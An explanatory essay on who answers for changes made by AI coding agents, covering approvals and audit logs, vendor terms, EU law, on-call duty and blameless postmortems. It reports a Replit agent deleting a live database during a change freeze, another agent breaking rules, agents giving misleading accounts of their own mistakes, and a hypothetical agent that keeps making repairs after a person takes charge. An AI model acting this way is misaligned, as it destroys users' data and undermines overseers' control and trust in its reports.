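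A *cryptographic signature* shows that the holder of a particular key signed something and that nobody has altered it since. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) points out that a valid signature doesn't make the signed claims true or complete, and that signing a record doesn't stop anyone from deleting it. Cursor's cloud agents sign every commit, so GitHub displays a "verified" badge beside them. The badge confirms that the code came from Cursor, but a hurried reader could easily think it means someone checked the code.

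### What approvals and audit logs show

An approval shows that an authorized account was used to click a button. Investigators can't learn from it how much the reviewer read, what they understood, or whether they had doubts.

GitHub's audit log, a history of actions in an organisation's account, adds little. Farrag and Saber found that its entry for a submitted review has no field for what the reviewer assessed or whether they approved the change or only commented on it. GitHub keeps these entries for 180 days and the log of Git events for only seven. The researchers conclude that, seven months after a merge, nobody could establish from the published record who had endorsed the change and on what basis. The claim about who endorsed it seems too strong, because the pull request's page on GitHub normally still shows who approved it. They are right about the basis, unless the reviewer wrote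 it down.

Many reviewers leave no record of what they checked. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 717 agent pull requests by hand, all from popular open-source projects. Of the 364 that people had merged, 79% showed neither a round of feedback nor any correction by a reviewer. Reviewers had presumably read some of these closely and found nothing to say, while others may have been merged unread. Of the 353 rejected requests, 33% had no visible reason for the rejection. When there is no comment, a later inquiry has only the reviewer's memory to rely on, which may be as unreliable as that of the pilots in Skitka's simulator.

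### Comparing what vendors build with what their terms require

Farrag and Saber asked whether such records could show that anyone had met the duties in vendors' contracts. They archived 121 items, including the documentation for four tools (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), pages on GitHub's own controls, and 18 policy documents from seven providers. They then looked for five things at each of the nine events from task assignment to deployment:

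- **Authority.** Who may take this step?
- **Execution.** Who took it, and under whose recorded identity?
- **Verification.** Who has to check, and does the software block progress until they do?
- **Consequence.** Do the terms make the provider or the user responsible for the output?
- **Record.** What evidence remains that the step happened?

Tools differ in whether they require a person to be involved in a merge. Copilot's agent can't approve or merge its own pull request, and Claude Code's auto mode blocks merging a change that no human has approved unless a person steps in, so both require a person. Cursor offers an agent that can approve a change if the risk is below a limit the customer has set. Devin's vendor recommends human review but lets users merge automatically.

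These safeguards are weaker than they sound because customers can switch most of them off. Claude Code's block, for example, applies only in auto mode. The researchers counted 15 mechanisms across the tools and GitHub that hold up work until a check has happened. Customers can turn 13 of them on or off, or get permission to bypass them.

The distinction between the tools has also changed since the researchers archived the pages in August 2026. On 1 September, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that administrators could let its review agent give approvals that count towards a project's required number. The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. cubic's *Auto-approval* and Greptile's *Auto-approve PRs* describe similar products for low-risk changes. An inquiry into an approval may therefore first have to establish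 whether a person gave it. GitHub's audit log has a field that marks AI agents, but Farrag and Saber found no page confirming that it would mark Cursor's agents.

### Cursor's approvals and GitHub's two sets of terms

Farrag and Saber describe two providers whose terms don't fit well with what their products do. One is Cursor, which became Grok Build on 30 November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026). Under clause 1.4 of Cursor's *Terms of Service*, users are responsible for evaluating the code it suggests and bear all the risks of using that code. The product described in Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* does some of that evaluation for them. It scores a change's risk, takes into account the customer's policy files and other review agents' findings, and can then approve the change.

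Farrag and Saber acknowledge that the terms and the product don't strictly contradict each other, because a customer who leaves the evaluation to a program can still be responsible for it. The documentation also warns that the product doesn't replace a full code review. The researchers object that the program's approval takes the same form as a person's, so nobody can tell from it whether the user evaluated anything.

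It can also be unclear whose standards the program applied. If a customer writes no instructions, the agent uses Cursor's default criteria. On Team plans, every member can edit the settings, so an engineer could in principle loosen the rules for their own changes. A useful record of a program's approval would therefore include the criteria in force at the time and who last edited them.

GitHub, the other provider, describes an agent in its documentation that writes commits and opens pull requests, but its terms for individual users describe a feature that takes input and returns output. Those users must review, test and validate the output before using it. Farrag and Saber searched three documents that apply to large business customers, who are the most likely to run many agents, and found no such duty. Other law may still require businesses to check, and GitHub's business terms refer to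 further documents that the researchers didn't collect.

Their most important finding is that the documentation describes records of actions at nearly every event, but none showing that users did the checking the terms require of them.

That finding is a claim that something is absent, and such claims are easy to get wrong. Farrag and Saber had made eight narrower claims that a vendor's documentation lacked something, and other readers refuted five of them. They advise weighing their main finding against that rate, although a second person has since reread the vendors' pages and confirmed the finding. They studied what vendors publish rather than what teams do, and they looked at no outages or disputes, so they can't show that the missing record has harmed anyone. A team can fill the gap itself by having reviewers state what they checked.

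### Who pays under the providers' terms

In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. The providers consistently give users rights in the code and leave them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful.

Some vendors also limit their liability. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at the greater of $100 or what the user has paid. Cursor's standard terms have a similar cap, but count only the last six months' payments. Under either, a user whose agent destroyed a valuable database could recover very little. Larger customers may get better terms. OpenAI offers some business customers protection against claims over its output, but not if they disabled or ignored the relevant safety features.

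The providers have a reasonable case for leaving so much to the customer. JetBrains requires users to confirm that the output suits their "given situation or application", which a vendor usually can't judge. The shop could have found out that its payment provider sometimes confirms late, but the maker of its coding agent had no way to know. Kainan and Hershman say that a provider can train a safer model, but the customer chooses the tools, credentials and checks around it. They work for JFrog, which sells software for controlling releases, so they have an interest in customers taking responsibility for those controls. Cursor says in its terms that it wouldn't offer the service without its limits on liability, and a vendor that had to cover every customer's outages would probably charge far more.

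This case gets weaker as agents do more on their own. Treude thinks the allocation made sense when people closely supervised a tool that suggested code, but is harder to justify when agents plan and carry out larger changes. An engineer can evaluate one suggested line before accepting it, but under clause 1.7 of Cursor's terms, a user who turns on automatic execution is solely responsible for the effects of code that runs before anyone has looked at it. The user chose that setting and can be expected to have limited what the agent could access. But customers can't inspect the model, and only the vendor can fix a fault that affects all of them. A vendor that owes each customer $100 has little legal reason to fix it quickly, though it may have commercial reasons.

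A fairer contract would leave customers responsible for how they use an agent and make vendors responsible for the safeguards they sell. If a customer sets a risk limit and the approval agent ignores it, the customer has done nothing wrong, and the vendor should bear more than a token share of the loss. Farrag and Saber suggest a smaller improvement in which the terms list each mode where the service approves or runs code by itself and state what the user must do in that mode. Developers would also need to see this list. Treude observes that products rarely display such duties, so developers may come across them only when they create an account.

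None of these terms determines who was at fault inside the customer's company. The "user" in a business contract is ordinarily the employer, so "the user is responsible" may mean that the company can't recover its losses from the vendor. It doesn't imply that the delegating engineer did anything wrong.

### What EU law adds

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 26(2), organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A reviewer with twelve minutes and no knowledge of payments would be unlikely to meet this standard. But Farrag and Saber note that nothing in the Act's classification makes coding agents high-risk, so these duties probably don't apply to the shop's agent. A company could still adopt the Article 26(2)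 standard in its own rules.

The revised EU Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Only people, not companies, can claim, and the Directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. So it wouldn't cover the shop's double charges or a company's loss of its business database.

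These records matter more to a team that uses agents to write, say, the software in a heating controller. The company that makes the controller is liable for a defect whether a person or an agent wrote the faulty line, and a contract with the customer can't remove that liability. Courts can also order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If it doesn't, they will presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A manufacturer with no record of how it tested an agent's code could find it hard to defend itself.

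### A minimal record for one change

A team needs surprisingly little to answer most later questions. An honest record of the payment retries, completed before the merge, might have looked like this:

| Question | Entry | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Who delegated the change? | The delegating engineer, by name | Software |
| What were the instructions? | "Retry payment requests that time out", with the plan the engineer accepted | Software |
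| Which agent did the work, and what could it reach? | The agent and model version. It could edit the shop's code and run the tests, but couldn't reach live systems. The platform team set this access | Software |
| What did people check? | The engineer ran the tests. The reviewer read the retry logic | Each person, for their own work |
| What did nobody check? | How the code behaves with the real payment provider. The tests used a simulated one | The engineer and the reviewer |
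| Who or what approved it, and under which rule? | The reviewer, under the manager's rule for ordinary changes | Software |

Nobody had thought of late confirmations, but the engineer could have known that the tests used a simulated provider. A note about the simulated provider would have given the on-call engineer a place to start investigating.

Kainan and Hershman propose a more elaborate record. Software would sign it and link it to the full logs of every agent session behind a commit. The record must name an accountable owner, but naming reviewers is optional, and it has no standard field for what nobody checked. In their example, the owner and the only reviewer are the same person. Such a record could be complete, signed and tamper-evident even if no second person had read the code. Their paper describes a design and reports no results from using it.

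Full logs are too long to replace a short record. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) collected 102,233 raw records from 45 coding-agent sessions, or about 2,270 per session. Logs cost little to store, but somebody has to search them, and they may contain passwords or customers' details. A sensible compromise is to restrict access to the logs and delete them after a fixed period, but keep the short record for as long as the code is in use.

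An agent that writes the short record from the logs may obscure important decisions. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) reports on a project that tried something similar under a nuclear industry quality standard. The AI-written summaries abbreviated or obscured the agent's decisions, though more detailed instructions could help preserve the important ones. People need to write the entries about their own checking, because an agent can't determine whether a reviewer read the tests closely or just scrolled past them.

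If those entries take three minutes per change, a team that reviews 70 changes a week would spend three and a half hours a week on them. Ten engineers can manage that, though it takes time they could spend reviewing. For routine changes that nobody reads, software can fill in the whole record, including the words "no person read this change".

Farrag and Saber mention the objection that reading code leaves no natural trace, so a required record would show only that the reviewer had filled it in. This will be true of some entries, but a false claim to have read a named file is easier to challenge than an approval that gives no details.

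A bigger danger is that managers will use the record mainly to find a culprit. If it names only the delegating engineer and the reviewer, those two are easy to blame, even if someone else set the deadline or built the unrealistic test. The table therefore also includes the team that set the agent's access and the manager's rule for approval. People who expect to be punished for what they disclose will soon write vague entries or list everything as unchecked. The company should tell them in advance who may read the record and why, and keep it out of performance reviews. It should also let engineers add that they asked for more time or narrower access and didn't get it.

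## On-call duty when agents change and repair live systems

The shop's record of what nobody checked is most useful while payments are still failing, because the engineer on call can use it to decide where to look. Monitoring software sends that engineer a *page*, an urgent phone alert that can come at any hour. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of 5 minutes for services that users depend on directly and 30 minutes for less urgent systems. Many teams have a secondary engineer who may take any pages the primary engineer misses. Whoever answers can change the live system, bring in colleagues and escalate to the developers.

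Serious incidents need more structure. In Google's *Managing Incidents*, an incident commander coordinates the response and only the operations team may change the system. To show why changes are restricted, the chapter describes a fictional engineer, Malcolm, who releases a well-meant fix without telling the person in charge and makes the outage far worse. When a shift ends, the commander tells a successor, "You're now the incident commander, okay?" and stays on the call until that person firmly agrees, so that one named person is always accountable for the response.

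Amazon puts developers on call for the services they build. Its chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, summed this up as "You build it, you run it" in an interview that Barr quotes in *ACM Queue*. Barr explains that developers soon learn how their systems work and have every reason to permanently fix faults that would otherwise wake them again. The principle is fair because the people who get woken also understand the service and can improve it. Developers who delegate the building to agents are still on call, but they may no longer understand the service.

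### When the author doesn't know the code

An engineer facing unfamiliar code has usually looked up its author and asked for help. In Maestro's *AI Fails Like We Do* (2026), a podcast, Sylvain Kalache points out that `git blame`, a command that shows who last changed each line, will still give a name, but that person may have prompted an agent and never learned what the code does. Bird (2026), in *AI Coded It, AI Shipped It, Who Owns It?*, argues that engineers used to own code because they wrote it and so understood it, and that they are now responsible for code they don't understand. Bird works for PagerDuty, which sells on-call software and has built an agent for incidents, but doesn't yet let agents ship its own code.

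At the online shop, the on-call engineer might wake the delegating engineer, who wrote a one-line task and accepted a plan. If the delegating engineer only skimmed the code, they can do little more than ask the agent about it. The on-call engineer has the authority to act but very little information or time, so it would be unfair to blame them for a slow diagnosis. The delegating engineer has more to answer for, because they put code that nobody on the team could explain into a payment system.

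Engineers have traditionally avoided this problem by undoing the deployment, since they don't need to understand a change to remove it. This works less well when changes are frequent. In *AI in SRE*, Google's account of using AI to keep its services running, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues warn that going back to an earlier version may also remove dozens of later changes, including security fixes. They recommend *feature flags*, settings that turn off one piece of code and leave the rest running. With a flag on the payment retries, the on-call engineer could have stopped the double charges without reading the code. They also want AI to write repairs quickly. This could help, but each repair is another change that nobody knows well.

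### From reading logs to making repairs

Papapanagiotou and colleagues divide the work of operations agents into five levels. At level 0, people do everything. At level 1, an agent investigates and a person decides what to do and does it. At level 2, the agent carries out a repair after a person approves it. At level 3, it acts alone in specific, well-defined situations, and at level 4 it would manage a whole incident, trying something else if its first repair failed. Google's AI Operator, which responds first to some alerts, works at level 2 for critical operations and level 3 for minor incidents. If it can't find the cause, it passes the incident and its notes to a person.

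Google worries most that an agent's mistake can spread faster and further than a person's, so AI Operator can't carry out repairs directly. It sends each request to a separate control system, which tests the action in a dry run, checks that it relates to an open incident and looks for conflicting repairs. If the risk seems high, the control system requires human approval for an action that the agent could otherwise have taken alone.

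Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that responds first when the company's system for building and testing code fails. It posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Its fixes are most often pull requests, which the on-call engineer reviews, merges and deploys. The agent also decides which alerts can wait until morning. If it wrongly holds back an alert, the engineer who sleeps through it has done nothing wrong, so whoever wrote the paging rules should answer for the missed page.

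Speakers at SREcon, a conference for reliability engineers, were more cautious in March 2026. Nash and Ostrow (2026) led a discussion, *AI in SRE*, about which uses were working and which were adding complexity and noise. In *AI Agents for Incident Response*, Budichenko recommended agents for sorting alerts and early analysis, but wanted people to verify final decisions and risky actions. According to one slide, the best agent correctly diagnosed only 11.34% of 335 real failures. That agent ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which current models have long overtaken, so the figure is weak evidence about today's agents. In *Human Factors in the Age of AI Ops*, Redick (2026) reported often seeing teams waste time on false alarms during outages, but that is one person's experience.

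### Mistaking a symptom for the cause

Alex Palcuie, whose job at Anthropic is to keep Claude running, explained at a London conference in 2026 why Claude couldn't yet take over on-call work. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie calls Claude "superhuman" at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve, requests to one model began failing, and Palcuie asked Claude to investigate. Within seconds it traced the errors to the code that processes images. It then noticed that about 200 accounts were all sending exactly 22 images and that someone had created some 4,000 similar accounts in the same period, and concluded that this was fraud. Without Claude, Palcuie would have filed a bug and not called the team that handles account abuse.

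Claude did much worse on a recurring fault in its own servers. The servers cache the work already done on each conversation so that they don't have to process the whole text again for every new word. If they lose the cache, they redo that work, and the graphs show requests doubling just as errors appear. Claude looked at this pattern and repeatedly recommended more servers, although the problem was the lost cache. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. Adding the lesson to its written instructions fixed this case, but Claude still confused correlation with causation in others. Palcuie thinks a new colleague would believe Claude's explanation immediately.

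The shop's retries could produce a similar graph. When the payment provider slows down, every payment that times out triggers another request, so requests and errors rise together. An agent might add servers, but customers would still pay twice. An engineer could make the same mistake, as Palcuie admits. A reversible experiment is often the best way to find the cause. If a recent change is easy to undo, Palcuie advises undoing it and seeing whether the errors stop. The shop's engineer would probably learn more from turning off the retries for five minutes than from a long explanation by the agent.

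Agents have improved since that talk. In DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), a podcast episode recorded in November, Nawaz Dhandala said he would hand the pager to an agent, though he wouldn't have six months earlier. His company, OneUptime, sells monitoring software. In the setup he describes, the agent investigates, writes a fix, then wakes a person to review and merge it.

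The 22 engineers who work on this product ship half a million lines of code a week and read almost none of it. Reading it all at about six lines a minute would take each of them about 60 hours a week. An engineer who merges a repair at 3 a.m. to code they have never read can confirm little more than that the repair looks plausible. Approving it shouldn't make them the main person to blame if it fails.

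### Less practice and harder incidents

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can add to its operators' problems instead of removing them. Operators get less practice because the automation does the routine work, but they remain responsible for whatever it can't handle, so they need more skill and training than before. Bainbridge also worried that automated systems were "riding on" the skills of people who had once done the job by hand, which later operators couldn't be expected to have. A talk published by InfoQ applies this warning to software incidents.

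In *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, Kalache (2026) predicts that agents will shorten most incidents but that complex ones will take much longer. Great Circle (2026) adds that engineers' knowledge goes out of date. An engineer who worked on a service last week may notice something odd that a colleague who hasn't touched it for months would miss.

Kalache gives no data for the prediction, and he works for Rootly, which has helped develop the kind of incident simulations he recommends. The available measurements are of speed. Google found that showing engineers an AI-generated theory of the cause cut the average time to contain an incident by 10%. The reduction was about 44% for incidents that its AI-assisted dashboards support. Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* reports that the company's own assistant found a cause 3.5 times faster, but in a single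 incident. None of these figures measures whether engineers became worse at working without the tools.

Average incident time can also fall while the worst incidents get longer. Suppose a company has 95 routine incidents that take 30 minutes each and 5 complex ones that take two hours each. The average is 34.5 minutes. If agents cut the routine incidents to 10 minutes but the complex ones now take four hours, the average falls to 21.5 minutes. A manager who saw only the average would miss the longer incidents, so companies should track complex incidents separately.

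The best argument against using on-call duty to keep engineers in practice is that they lose sleep. Palcuie calls on-call "a tax we levy on humans", who have to step in because the systems they run can't yet maintain themselves. On a small rota, an engineer might be woken at 3 a.m. and again at 4.30, then have to be at work at 9. Google notes that night shifts harm people's health and that stress hormones can impair decisions. An engineer who has slept may well handle a difficult incident better than an exhausted one with more recent practice.

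Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills artificially, and want engineers to set limits for agents and judge their performance instead. That makes sense for routine commands, but AI Operator still passes the incidents it can't diagnose to people, so some engineers still need to be good at diagnosis. Google's own on-call chapter warns that engineers on very quiet systems lose touch with them. It recommends that every engineer be on call at least once or twice a quarter and that teams rehearse incidents together.

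Kalache and Bird point to airlines, which make pilots practise rare emergencies in simulators. Bird concedes that software incidents are harder to rehearse because they don't repeat exactly and agents keep changing. Having engineers handle some routine daytime incidents themselves would be cheaper than simulation and would follow Bainbridge's advice to give operators regular hands-on control.

Checking an agent's diagnosis takes time as well as skill, so a company that wants engineers to check has to accept some slower repairs. In *Common reverberations of introducing AI*, Allspaw (2026) imagines a company that introduces an agent to shorten incidents and rewards fast repairs, but doesn't treat checking the agent's answers as work. When a wrong repair makes an outage worse, the company concludes that "the engineer should have verified before acting". The case is invented, but it shows how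 an on-call engineer could end up in a moral crumple zone.

### What outage surveys can show

A survey of 300 senior engineering leaders suggests that many on-call engineers already have to deal with code their teams don't understand. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of the leaders had seen a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. They said 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it. Their engineers spent an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code, and 93% of the leaders said an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem.

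InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that the research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools and so benefits if debugging looks like a serious problem. The respondents were leaders at large US and UK companies with complex, critical software, and they estimated how other people spend their time.

The survey also can't show that AI-written code fails more often, because a figure as high as 81% could arise even if it doesn't. Suppose a company has five incidents caused by code changes in six months, and AI helped with half of all its changes. Even if AI-assisted changes fail only as often as others, the chance that at least one of the five incidents involved AI is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The 35%, even as a rough estimate, matters more to whoever is on call.

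### A rota with 500 changes a week

Agents can overload an on-call rota without making code any worse. Suppose a company releases 200 changes a week, 4% of them fail, and each failure causes one incident. Eight engineers share the rota, the minimum Google recommends for a single site that always has two people on call. Google has found that an incident takes an average of six hours of work, including the repair, the postmortem and follow-up fixes, so it allows at most two per 12-hour shift. If the company adopts coding agents and releases 500 changes a week at the same failure rate, incidents rise from eight to 20 a week.

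| | 200 changes a week | 500 changes a week |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents a week | 8 | 20 |
| Hours of incident work | 48 | 120 |
| Share of the engineers' working time | 15% | 37.5% |
| Average incidents per 12-hour shift | 0.57 | 1.43 |
| Shifts with more than two incidents | About one every three and a half weeks | About 2.4 a week |

The last row assumes that failures arrive independently and evenly around the clock. With an average of 1.43 incidents per shift, the chance of more than two is

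1 − e^(−1.43) × (1 + 1.43 + 1.43²/2) ≈ 0.17

and there are 14 shifts in a week. In practice, failures would probably cluster in the hours after deployments, making those shifts worse.

If the company followed Google's practice of limiting on-call work to a quarter of an engineer's time, it would need 12 engineers instead of 8. Alternatively, it could release fewer changes or cut the failure rate to 1.6%, which would bring incidents back to eight a week.

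It could also use an operations agent. If the agent repaired 12 of the 20 failures and a person spent half an hour checking each repair, the total would fall to 54 hours. But the remaining eight incidents would tend to be the difficult ones. If they took nine hours each, the total would be 78 hours, just within Google's limit. The engineers would still handle eight incidents a week themselves, as many as before, so they wouldn't necessarily lose practice overall. But new engineers would lose the easy incidents they used to learn from.

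The manager who decided to release 500 changes should answer for whether the on-call rota can cope with them. If managers ignore the problem, Google's reliability teams can, in extreme cases, "give back the pager", which makes the developers solely responsible for on-call duty until the system meets the reliability team's standards. A similar rule would give engineers who delegate to agents a good reason to read what they release.

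### Owners, repairs and the off switch

Every change needs a human owner whom the on-call engineer can reach. Anthropic gives every pull request a named owner, but naming someone does little good at 2 a.m. if that person is asleep or knows nothing about the code. Before release, the owner should write down how to turn the change off and what might go wrong. A company could deploy payment changes in the morning and have the owner stay reachable for the first day, after which the team's own rota takes over. Being reachable at night is on-call work, so the company should pay for it or give time off. If an owner leaves, their manager should name another.

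Each automatic repair also needs somebody to answer for it. This can't simply be whoever happens to be on call, because they may be asleep when the agent acts. The person who allowed that type of repair in advance should answer for it, while an engineer who approves a particular repair answers for that approval. The shop might set these rules:

| Repair | What the agent may do | Who answers for it |
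|---|---|---|
| Restart a web server that has stopped responding | Act alone, up to three times an hour | The head of the platform team, who allowed it |
| Undo a deployment or turn off a feature | Prepare the repair and wait | The on-call engineer who approves it |
| Change payment code or customer records | Investigate and suggest a repair | The engineer who makes the change |

Google gives its agents identities separate from people's, so its logs can show whether an agent or an engineer acted.

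The on-call engineer also needs the right to switch the agent off. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes Boris Tane's proposal that agents respond first and page a person only for something "genuinely novel, with the evidence already assembled". Tane has started a company based on this idea. Hochstein expects the approach to work in many cases, but fears an incident in which the agent's repairs make things worse before anyone is called. The engineer would then have to work out both the original fault and what the agent had done, perhaps while it was still making changes.

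An agent that keeps making repairs after a person has taken charge is doing what Malcolm did. Its permission to change the system should end as soon as an engineer takes command, and only that engineer should be able to restore that permission. Google has a "Red Button" that pauses all agent actions in progress and can block new ones. The on-call engineer should be able to use a control like this without asking anyone, and nobody should penalise them if the agent turns out to have been right.

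A team can realistically switch the agent off only if it can manage without it. In *AI in SRE*, a shorter article from Google, Malesevic and Heiser require backup options and plans for AI failures. Palcuie has to be able to repair Claude without Claude's help, since Claude may be what has failed. The shop should rehearse at least one payment outage with its operations agent switched off.

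## Holding a blameless postmortem and deciding on consequences

Once payments work again, the shop's staff have to find out what caused the failure and decide whether anyone should face consequences. Many software companies start with a *blameless postmortem*, a written review of the conditions that led to an incident, without punishment for honest mistakes. Google's *Postmortem Culture* traces the idea to healthcare and aviation, where mistakes can kill. The best-known account for software is an essay by John Allspaw, technology chief of the online marketplace Etsy, first published in 2012 (Etsy, 2013).

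### Why people who don't fear punishment say more

An engineer who contributed to a failure can tell investigators what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they expected and what they assumed. Logs may show the actions and some of the effects, but not the expectations or assumptions. Allspaw argues that an engineer who fears a reprimand has a reason to leave those details out. Managers then know less about how people really work, dangers go unnoticed, and another failure becomes more likely.

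Allspaw therefore treats a mistake as something to explain. The engineer wouldn't have taken the action unless it made sense at the time, and investigators need to know why it did. Because the engineer knows the most about the error, they have to give colleagues a detailed account and help design the remedy. According to *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made*, some engineers at Etsy went further and emailed colleagues across the company to warn them against repeating a mistake.

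Aviation and healthcare use the term *just culture* for a workplace that tries to balance learning from failures with accountability for them. Dekker (2008) argues in *Just culture* that blame can make people less accountable, because they give fewer accounts of what they did. Most of the evidence comes from criminal cases. Incident reports fell by 50% after prosecutors charged air traffic controllers over a near miss. In New Zealand, prosecutors won access to the cockpit recording of a 1995 crash that killed four people, and other pilots soon began disabling their recorders.

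A warning from a manager is much milder than a manslaughter charge, so it probably silences people less. These cases also concern what people report, so they don't show that blameless reviews prevent failures. Google is confident that its postmortems have led to fewer outages, but the chapter gives no figures.

Blamelessness can also conflict with Bovens' test of accountability, which requires that consequences be possible. A company that promised never to act on anything it learned would rule them out. Dekker partly resolves this by distinguishing backward-looking accountability, which means deciding who should be punished for what happened, from forward-looking accountability, which means deciding who must fix the problem. An engineer who has to deliver a repair by Friday and report on it faces a consequence without being punished. That is enough for most failures, but not when someone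 knowingly ignored a serious danger.

### What a blameless review can hide

Dekker's *Just Culture* acknowledges a common suspicion that its approach lets people escape accountability. After a 1996 airliner crash killed 110 people, the editor of an aviation magazine defended the prosecution of mechanics who had failed to put caps on oxygen generators, arguing that people need "some fear" of the consequences of bad work. Dekker replies that threats deter people from reporting errors, not from making them. This is convincing for slips, which nobody chooses to make, but less so for a reviewer who approves code unread, because that is a choice and the prospect of a consequence might change it.

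Blameless language can also become evasive. Google's version of the postmortem assumes that everyone meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. If a reviewer never opened the file that mattered, the assumption that they did the right thing is false, and a team that insists on it can't record one of its most important findings. *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* warns engineers not to shy away from talking about mistakes. PagerDuty's *The Blameless Postmortem* recommends asking how somebody made a mistake instead of who made it. A postmortem can follow both recommendations by recording that the reviewer approved the change after four minutes, without calling the reviewer lazy.

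Managers may benefit even more from a blameless postmortem than careless engineers do. They designed much of the system, and they won't have to change it if the postmortem concludes that "the system failed" and nobody may ask who set the deadline. Dekker calls it unfair to give people too little authority over their work and then hold them accountable for the results. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, recommends following aviation, where inquiries almost always examine the organisation's decisions about matters like training and maintenance. A software postmortem should record managers' decisions in the same detail as an engineer's commands. At Google, senior engineers check whether each draft postmortem goes deep enough into the causes. If those engineers also set the deadlines, somebody else should check it too.

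### An agent's account of its own mistake

In a postmortem, investigators ask everyone involved what they were thinking, and they may ask the agent too. The agent's answers are much weaker evidence than the candid accounts Allspaw wants from engineers, even when they read just as frankly. When a Replit agent deleted a live database during a change freeze, it produced an admission that it had run unauthorised commands, according to Fortune. The agent at PocketOS produced a list of the rules it had broken.

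*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model has no access to the internal processes that produced its output, and that it may give a coherent but misleading reason because that reason suits the person asking. If an investigator asks an agent why it ignored a rule, the agent will probably give a reason, even if the rule was never in the text it was working from.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that models that criticise themselves well don't necessarily judge well. Six leading models tried to identify a teenager's answer, then learned which one it was and explained their mistakes. The most self-critical model mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations and began 108 by thanking the user. It also relied more than any other model on the stereotypes it described.

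People also invent reasons for their choices. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites a 1977 paper by Nisbett and Wilson in which healthy people gave plausible explanations that didn't match how they had chosen. An engineer's account therefore needs checking too. But the engineer at least remembers what happened, whereas an agent questioned in a new session has only the text someone gives it.

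An agent's explanation can still be worth reading. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation helped other models predict what it would do in similar cases. For the best-performing models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But some explanations were highly misleading. In a dilemma about whether a car should swerve, one model's choice contradicted its stated reason after the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. Investigators should treat an agent's explanation as a lead to test against other evidence.

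### What to save on the first day

The better evidence comes from the time of the failure. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend keeping the user's instructions, the vendor's standing instructions to the model, everything the agent read, its actions, the responses and errors it received, and the exact model version. They also recommend keeping its *reasoning traces*, the notes a model writes as it works. A trace may contain a false assumption that explains the failure, although it doesn't always reflect the reasoning behind the action.

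*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds the identity the agent used for each action, which helps investigators tell whether the agent had too much access or bypassed a control. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) includes changes to the agent's task or permissions. It also calls for records about the organisation, such as its documented safeguards and how people approve work or escalate problems. The minimal record of a change covers some of this and shows investigators where to look for the rest.

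Someone has to copy the logs quickly. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and normally stored nothing for some approved customers who had agreements to that effect. A team that began its inquiry five weeks after a failure might find the vendor's copy gone. The incident commander should name someone to do this before the incident ends.

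Investigators can also rerun the same task with an agent, which they can't do with an engineer. If they have the same model and materials, they can change one thing at a time and see whether the mistake disappears. Ezell and colleagues want vendors to give investigators access to the original version for serious incidents.

### "User error" and "the AI did it"

Allspaw borrows a distinction from the book *Behind Human Error*. In a "first story", human error caused the failure and people should be more careful. In a "second story", the error is an effect of weaknesses deeper in the organisation. Amazon's "user error" was a first story about the Kiro outage, and "the AI did it" would have been another, because both explanations name one participant without looking for deeper causes.

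*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 events, describes agent failures as system failures, in which a model's behaviour combines with credentials, access and delegated authority to cause harm. Sometimes the model doesn't malfunction. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that an agent can faithfully carry out a dangerous instruction from a user it has every reason to trust.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a practical postmortem protocol, applied to 22 failures in one live agent system. All of them went unnoticed for a time because every automated indicator stayed green. For each failure, the postmortem had to identify a *trigger* that set it off, an *amplifier* that spread it and a *concealer* that hid it, and explain why it happened then and not earlier. The protocol required all this before any fix, but if customers' data is still exposed, the team should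 stop the harm first.

People can also settle on a cause before an inquiry begins. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and several others, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. The outages drew attention to AI. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the affected companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. Microsoft partly blamed a "latent defect" in a network fix and said that its outage didn't stem from AI or agents.

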